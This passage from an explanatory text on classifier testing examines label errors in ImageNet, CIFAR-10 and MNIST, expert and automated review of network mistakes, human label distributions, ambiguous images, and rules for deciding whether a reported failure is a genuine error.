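| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
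| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |

How much a tester should trust a label depends on the dataset. People rejected 15% of the flagged MNIST labels but 54% of the flagged ImageNet labels. Only about half of the rejected ImageNet labels had a clear replacement.

Northcutt and colleagues put ImageNet's label error rate at 5.83% and call this a lower bound, since nobody checked the images that the software didn't flag. The figure includes 597 images for which the original label and the suggested one were both right, but without them it is 4.6%. They also warn that some corrections were wrong even when all five workers agreed on them.

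Correcting the labels didn't change how networks ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. A tester who only wants to compare overall accuracy can often tolerate a few wrong labels, but they do much more harm in a list of failures, where they make up a larger share of the images.

### Experts review a strong network's mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues measured how many labels can be wrong or missing when a panel lists several acceptable labels for an image. They tested ViT-3B, a network with three billion adjustable weights, on 20,000 ImageNet images that an earlier panel had labeled this way. The network still appeared to make 676 mistakes.

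Five reviewers judged the outputs that the earlier panel hadn't considered. They voted separately, then discussed every image they disagreed on, because one reviewer sometimes noticed evidence that the others had missed. In one case, the network had labelled a plain yellow car a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, and found that its taxis were the same model as the car and had the same style of number plate.

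After the panel had also re-examined the older cases, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) turned out to be correct, unclear or judged against a faulty label. The panel classed about 41% of the remaining 378 as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knew the classes. In one of these, the network called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Minor mistakes included confusing two breeds of large white dog.

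The researchers then tested a second network, which gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed. The panel found 82 of these correct and another ten problematic. A list of acceptable labels is therefore never quite complete, because a new classifier can give a correct answer that nobody has thought of.

The panel may have been somewhat generous to the network. Its members were the paper's authors, and they could see the network's answer and score while judging. They also reviewed only apparent mistakes, so the review could raise the network's measured accuracy but was unlikely to catch wrong answers that had been marked correct.

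Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M from 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks had made a major mistake. They tried to list every acceptable label for each image. Another network, which they hadn't used to choose the images, labelled 42 of them correctly. As with ImageNet-A, a network may score higher partly because it fails on different photographs than the original four networks did, but here the tester can be more confident that a recorded failure is real.

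### Sorting mistakes automatically

A review like this takes experts a long time. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote software that sorts apparent mistakes and used it on 962 networks. It assigns each mistake to the first description that fits:

1. The output is an equivalent or broader name for the label, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
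2. The output names something else in the image, according to labels that people have collected.
3. The output and a correct label belong to the same group of similar classes, such as "cornet" and "French horn". The researchers defined 161 groups by hand.
4. The image shows something that isn't on ImageNet's list, and the output is a similar class that is.
5. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had marked the image as an unusual example of its class.
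6. The output often appears in pictures alongside a correct label, as skis do with ski masks.

The software classifies any remaining mistake as a model failure. More accurate networks made fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of their mistakes fell into this category.

Of the 378 ViT-3B mistakes that the panel had confirmed, the software left 62 unexplained. It gave the same explanation as the panel for 231 of the other 316 (73.1%). For mistakes involving objects that tend to appear together, it matched the panel on only seven of 52.

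A mistake can have an explanation and still be a genuine error. A cornet isn't a French horn, so confusing them is an error, and it would matter to a shop that sells instruments. An answer that differs from the label is correct only if it is an equivalent name or names an object that the label overlooked. The software recognises overlooked objects from lists that people made, so it counts a new network's correct answer as a mistake if the answer isn't on those lists. It is therefore better at sorting errors that have already been confirmed than at confirming them.

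### Relabelling ImageNet again in 2026

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough check of the validation set so far. They trained seven annotators, who worked on groups of related classes and studied the pictures in each class before labelling any. The annotators could also see labels suggested by software.

The original rule was to label every visible object. It was dropped because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the labels depended on how carefully each person searched the picture. The final rule covers only objects that stand out when someone first sees the picture.

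Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the images have several correct labels, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier efforts. They attribute the higher figure to their early attempt to label everything.

By a 2026 count, about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the mislabeled images, 1,886 show nothing on ImageNet's list of classes, and another 4,150 show something on the list but not what the label says. Other estimates range from 5.83% (Northcutt and colleagues) to roughly 20% (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). The 12% figure partly reflects new class definitions that the annotators wrote to fit the pictures, so it doesn't count only careless mistakes.

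The new labels also reveal mistakes that were counted as correct under the original labels. EVA-02, the most accurate network in the comparison, scored 91.33% with the original labels and 91.38% with the new ones. But its scores for the separate groups of images imply that, for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images, it had returned an original label that was wrong. A tester who wants to catch such errors has to check a sample of the answers marked correct as well as those marked wrong.

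Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong, and at least 436 of the 18,574 labels in the ObjectNet images they checked. They looked at images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, that shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A, it differed from the label 14.80% of the time, and they attribute the excess to wrong labels:

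(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 images ≈ 433

This estimate assumes that the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. But ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen because networks misclassified them, so some of the 433 may be genuine errors by both models. If the estimate is right, a classifier that never made a mistake would score about 94% on ImageNet-A, just above the 92.6% that Perception Encoder has already reached.

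### CIFAR-10H: keeping every answer

A list of acceptable labels doesn't record how strongly people favour each one. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. The 2,571 participants chose one of the ten classes for each image they saw. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each class for each image.

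A tester can compare these shares with the classifier's softmax scores by using cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of people choosing the label × ln of the classifier's score for it)

A lower cross-entropy means a closer match between a classifier's scores and people's answers. Suppose people's answers for an image split 60%, 35% and 5%. A classifier with scores of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 has a cross-entropy of 0.82, while one with scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 1.85. Both return the same label, but the second gives it a score of 0.98 when only 60% of people chose it.

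Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of answers instead of single labels. This raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar photographs. It also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong.

The shares are less useful for deciding whether one answer is wrong. Participants had no time limit, but they were asked to be quick as well as accurate, and they averaged about 4.5 seconds per image. An answer that 5% of them gave may be a reasonable reading or a misclick. They also couldn't answer "none of these", so an unreadable image would receive a wide spread of answers. With 51 judges, a measured share of 60% could easily be 47% or 73% in a larger group.

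### Deliberately ambiguous images

Ambiguous images are rare in some datasets. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier's scores were most spread out. They found only 18 that might be ambiguous, and a few that clearly were. Most of the others were spoiled images or clear digits that were hard for the classifier.

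They call an image x truly ambiguous if

P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c

where P(c | x) is the true probability that x belongs to class c. This depends on the image and the task, not on any classifier. A generator such as DeepJanus finds images on the border between a classifier's answers, but a badly trained classifier may put that border through the middle of perfectly clear fives.

Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess, a generator that deliberately makes ambiguous images. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, such as 4 and 9, because in a latent space with all ten digits, the path between two of them may pass through a third. A discriminator network pushes the two classes into separate clusters. If one cluster is centred at −3 and the other at 3, points near 0 should produce shapes that could be either digit. The discriminator also estimates the probability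 of each class, and AmbiGuess keeps a test image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

The researchers made 10,000 test images in the style of MNIST, each meant to resemble two digits, and tested networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits. When only the slightly more probable digit counted as correct, the networks were right on 53% of the images. But on 95% of the images, they gave their two highest scores to the two intended digits. Marking against a single label would therefore count almost half of the networks' answers as failures, although nearly all of those answers were reasonable.

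These results don't establish that people find the images ambiguous. The networks had trained on similar images with labels from the same generator, and with networks trained only on ordinary digits, the 95% figure fell to 32%. The researchers also inspected samples themselves, but independent judges would give stronger evidence.

### Three rules for counting an error

A tester can count an output as an error if it differs from the dataset label, if it differs from the majority human answer, or if it is not an answer that informed people accept.

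In an invented example, a small blurred photograph of an animal has the dataset label "dog". Of 100 judges, 60 choose "cat", 35 choose "dog" and 5 choose "frog". The tester then asks which other labels they would accept. Most say the animal could be either a cat or a dog, and the five who chose "frog" change their minds after a second look.

| Classifier's output | Dataset label: dog | Majority answer: cat | Accepted answers: cat or dog |
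|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Dog | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Frog | Error | Error | Error |

Scoring against the dataset label takes no extra work and lets researchers compare their results with older ones. But it counts a classifier's answer of "cat" as an error whenever the label differs, even if most people also see a cat in the image.

The majority answer can correct a wrong dataset label, but it still allows only one answer for an image that has two. It is also unreliable with few judges. Two judges picked at random from the 100 would both say "cat" about 36% of the time, both say "dog" about 12% of the time, and disagree about half the time.

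Using the accepted answers best separates the classifier's mistakes from doubts about the image, and it is the only rule that fits the definition of a genuine error. It requires a second question, because the votes alone aren't enough to tell which answers people would accept. Suppose another photograph shows a desk, and the judges again split 60, 35 and 5, between "keyboard", "mouse" and "mug". If all three objects are plainly there, all three answers are correct. Ignoring answers with less than 10% of the votes would wrongly reject "mug", but accepting every answer would wrongly accept "frog" for the earlier photograph.

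This rule can be too lenient when an image contains many objects. A wildlife camera that returns "fence" for an ox beside a fence has named something in the picture, but its users want to know which animal is there. The developers can prevent this by stating that the label must name the animal. The organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest avoided the problem by excluding any image on which the judges weren't unanimous, but a tester who did the same would never learn how the classifier handles the blurred animal.

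Sometimes the correct label is known from a source other than the picture. If the photographer confirms that the animal was a dog, "cat" is wrong, and a tester estimating how often the system gives users wrong information should count it as an error. That error still isn't evidence that the classifier performs poorly on images, since the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

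### Who should judge

People find some animals harder to identify than everyday objects such as mugs. Few can tell a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees, for example. Among the human experts whose answers Vasudevan and colleagues rescored, the best correctly labelled 99.0% of images of objects but only 95.4% of images of animals and other organisms. ViT-3B scored 98.1% on objects and 97.4% on organisms. When the network and even a well-prepared person disagree about an organism, the person may therefore be the one who is wrong.

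Adding more crowd workers doesn't help if most of them confuse the same two species. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for such classes, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. An earlier relabelling project by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), left out most wild animals because they were too hard to label reliably. For the later 2026 set, the annotators looked up species on iNaturalist, where experts check identifications. They changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

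Software can help annotators notice what they have missed. When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators adopted or added its answer about half of the time. They kept their own answer in the other half, so replacing them with the model would have introduced new mistakes. The labels may also share the mistakes of the model under test if it is related to the model that helped produce them.

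Judges also need enough time. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by random patterns that cut short their processing of the image. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the pictures to make ten networks choose the wrong class. The changes were visible but, in the researchers' view, too small to change which class someone with unlimited time would choose.

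People might have scored lower on these pictures only because the changes made them harder to see. The researchers therefore added the same pattern of changes upside down to other copies, which spoils the picture about as much without pointing to the other class. They also showed pictures for which both choices were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would see a dog, to test whether the changes affected which wrong answer people chose. They report that the altered images did influence people's choices.

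Crowd workers usually see an image for seconds, so the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues doesn't show that the changes would mislead them too. It does show that a person's first impression can be wrong in the same direction as a network's. Elsayed and colleagues treated the unaltered picture's label, not people's answers after a glimpse, as correct. Testers likewise shouldn't rely on a glimpse, and should let judges enlarge the image and look for as long as they like.

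### Judging a reported failure

A tester can settle most reported failures by answering four questions in order:

1. **Is the image valid?** People who know the task look at the image without seeing the expected label or the classifier's output. They must be able to answer that it shows nothing on the list. If they do, the image belongs in the rejection test.
2. **Which labels are acceptable?** Each judge names every label that they would accept, not only the best one. The tester then shows them the expected label and the output, mixed with a few other labels and without saying which is which. This helps them notice overlooked objects without encouraging them to side with the classifier. They discuss any disagreement, and bring in an expert if it depends on specialist knowledge.
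3. **Is the output among them?** If it is, the classifier has made no error, and the tester corrects the label. If it isn't, the failure is a genuine error. If the judges still can't agree whether to accept the output, the tester reports the image separately instead of counting it either way.
4. **Does the failure recur on similar images?** The tester tries small crops of the image, new images of the same kind and, if possible, a retrained copy of the classifier.

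Suppose the classifier returned "frog" for the blurred animal. The judges agree that the image shows an animal on the list, accept "cat" and "dog", and reject "frog", so the failure is a genuine error. The tester then collects 50 more photographs of cats and dogs in poor light that people can still label. If the classifier calls 12 of them frogs, the developers have a weakness to correct and can use the new photographs to see what kind of training images to add. If the classifier calls none of them frogs, the original failure is still a genuine error, but it gives the developers little reason to retrain the classifier.
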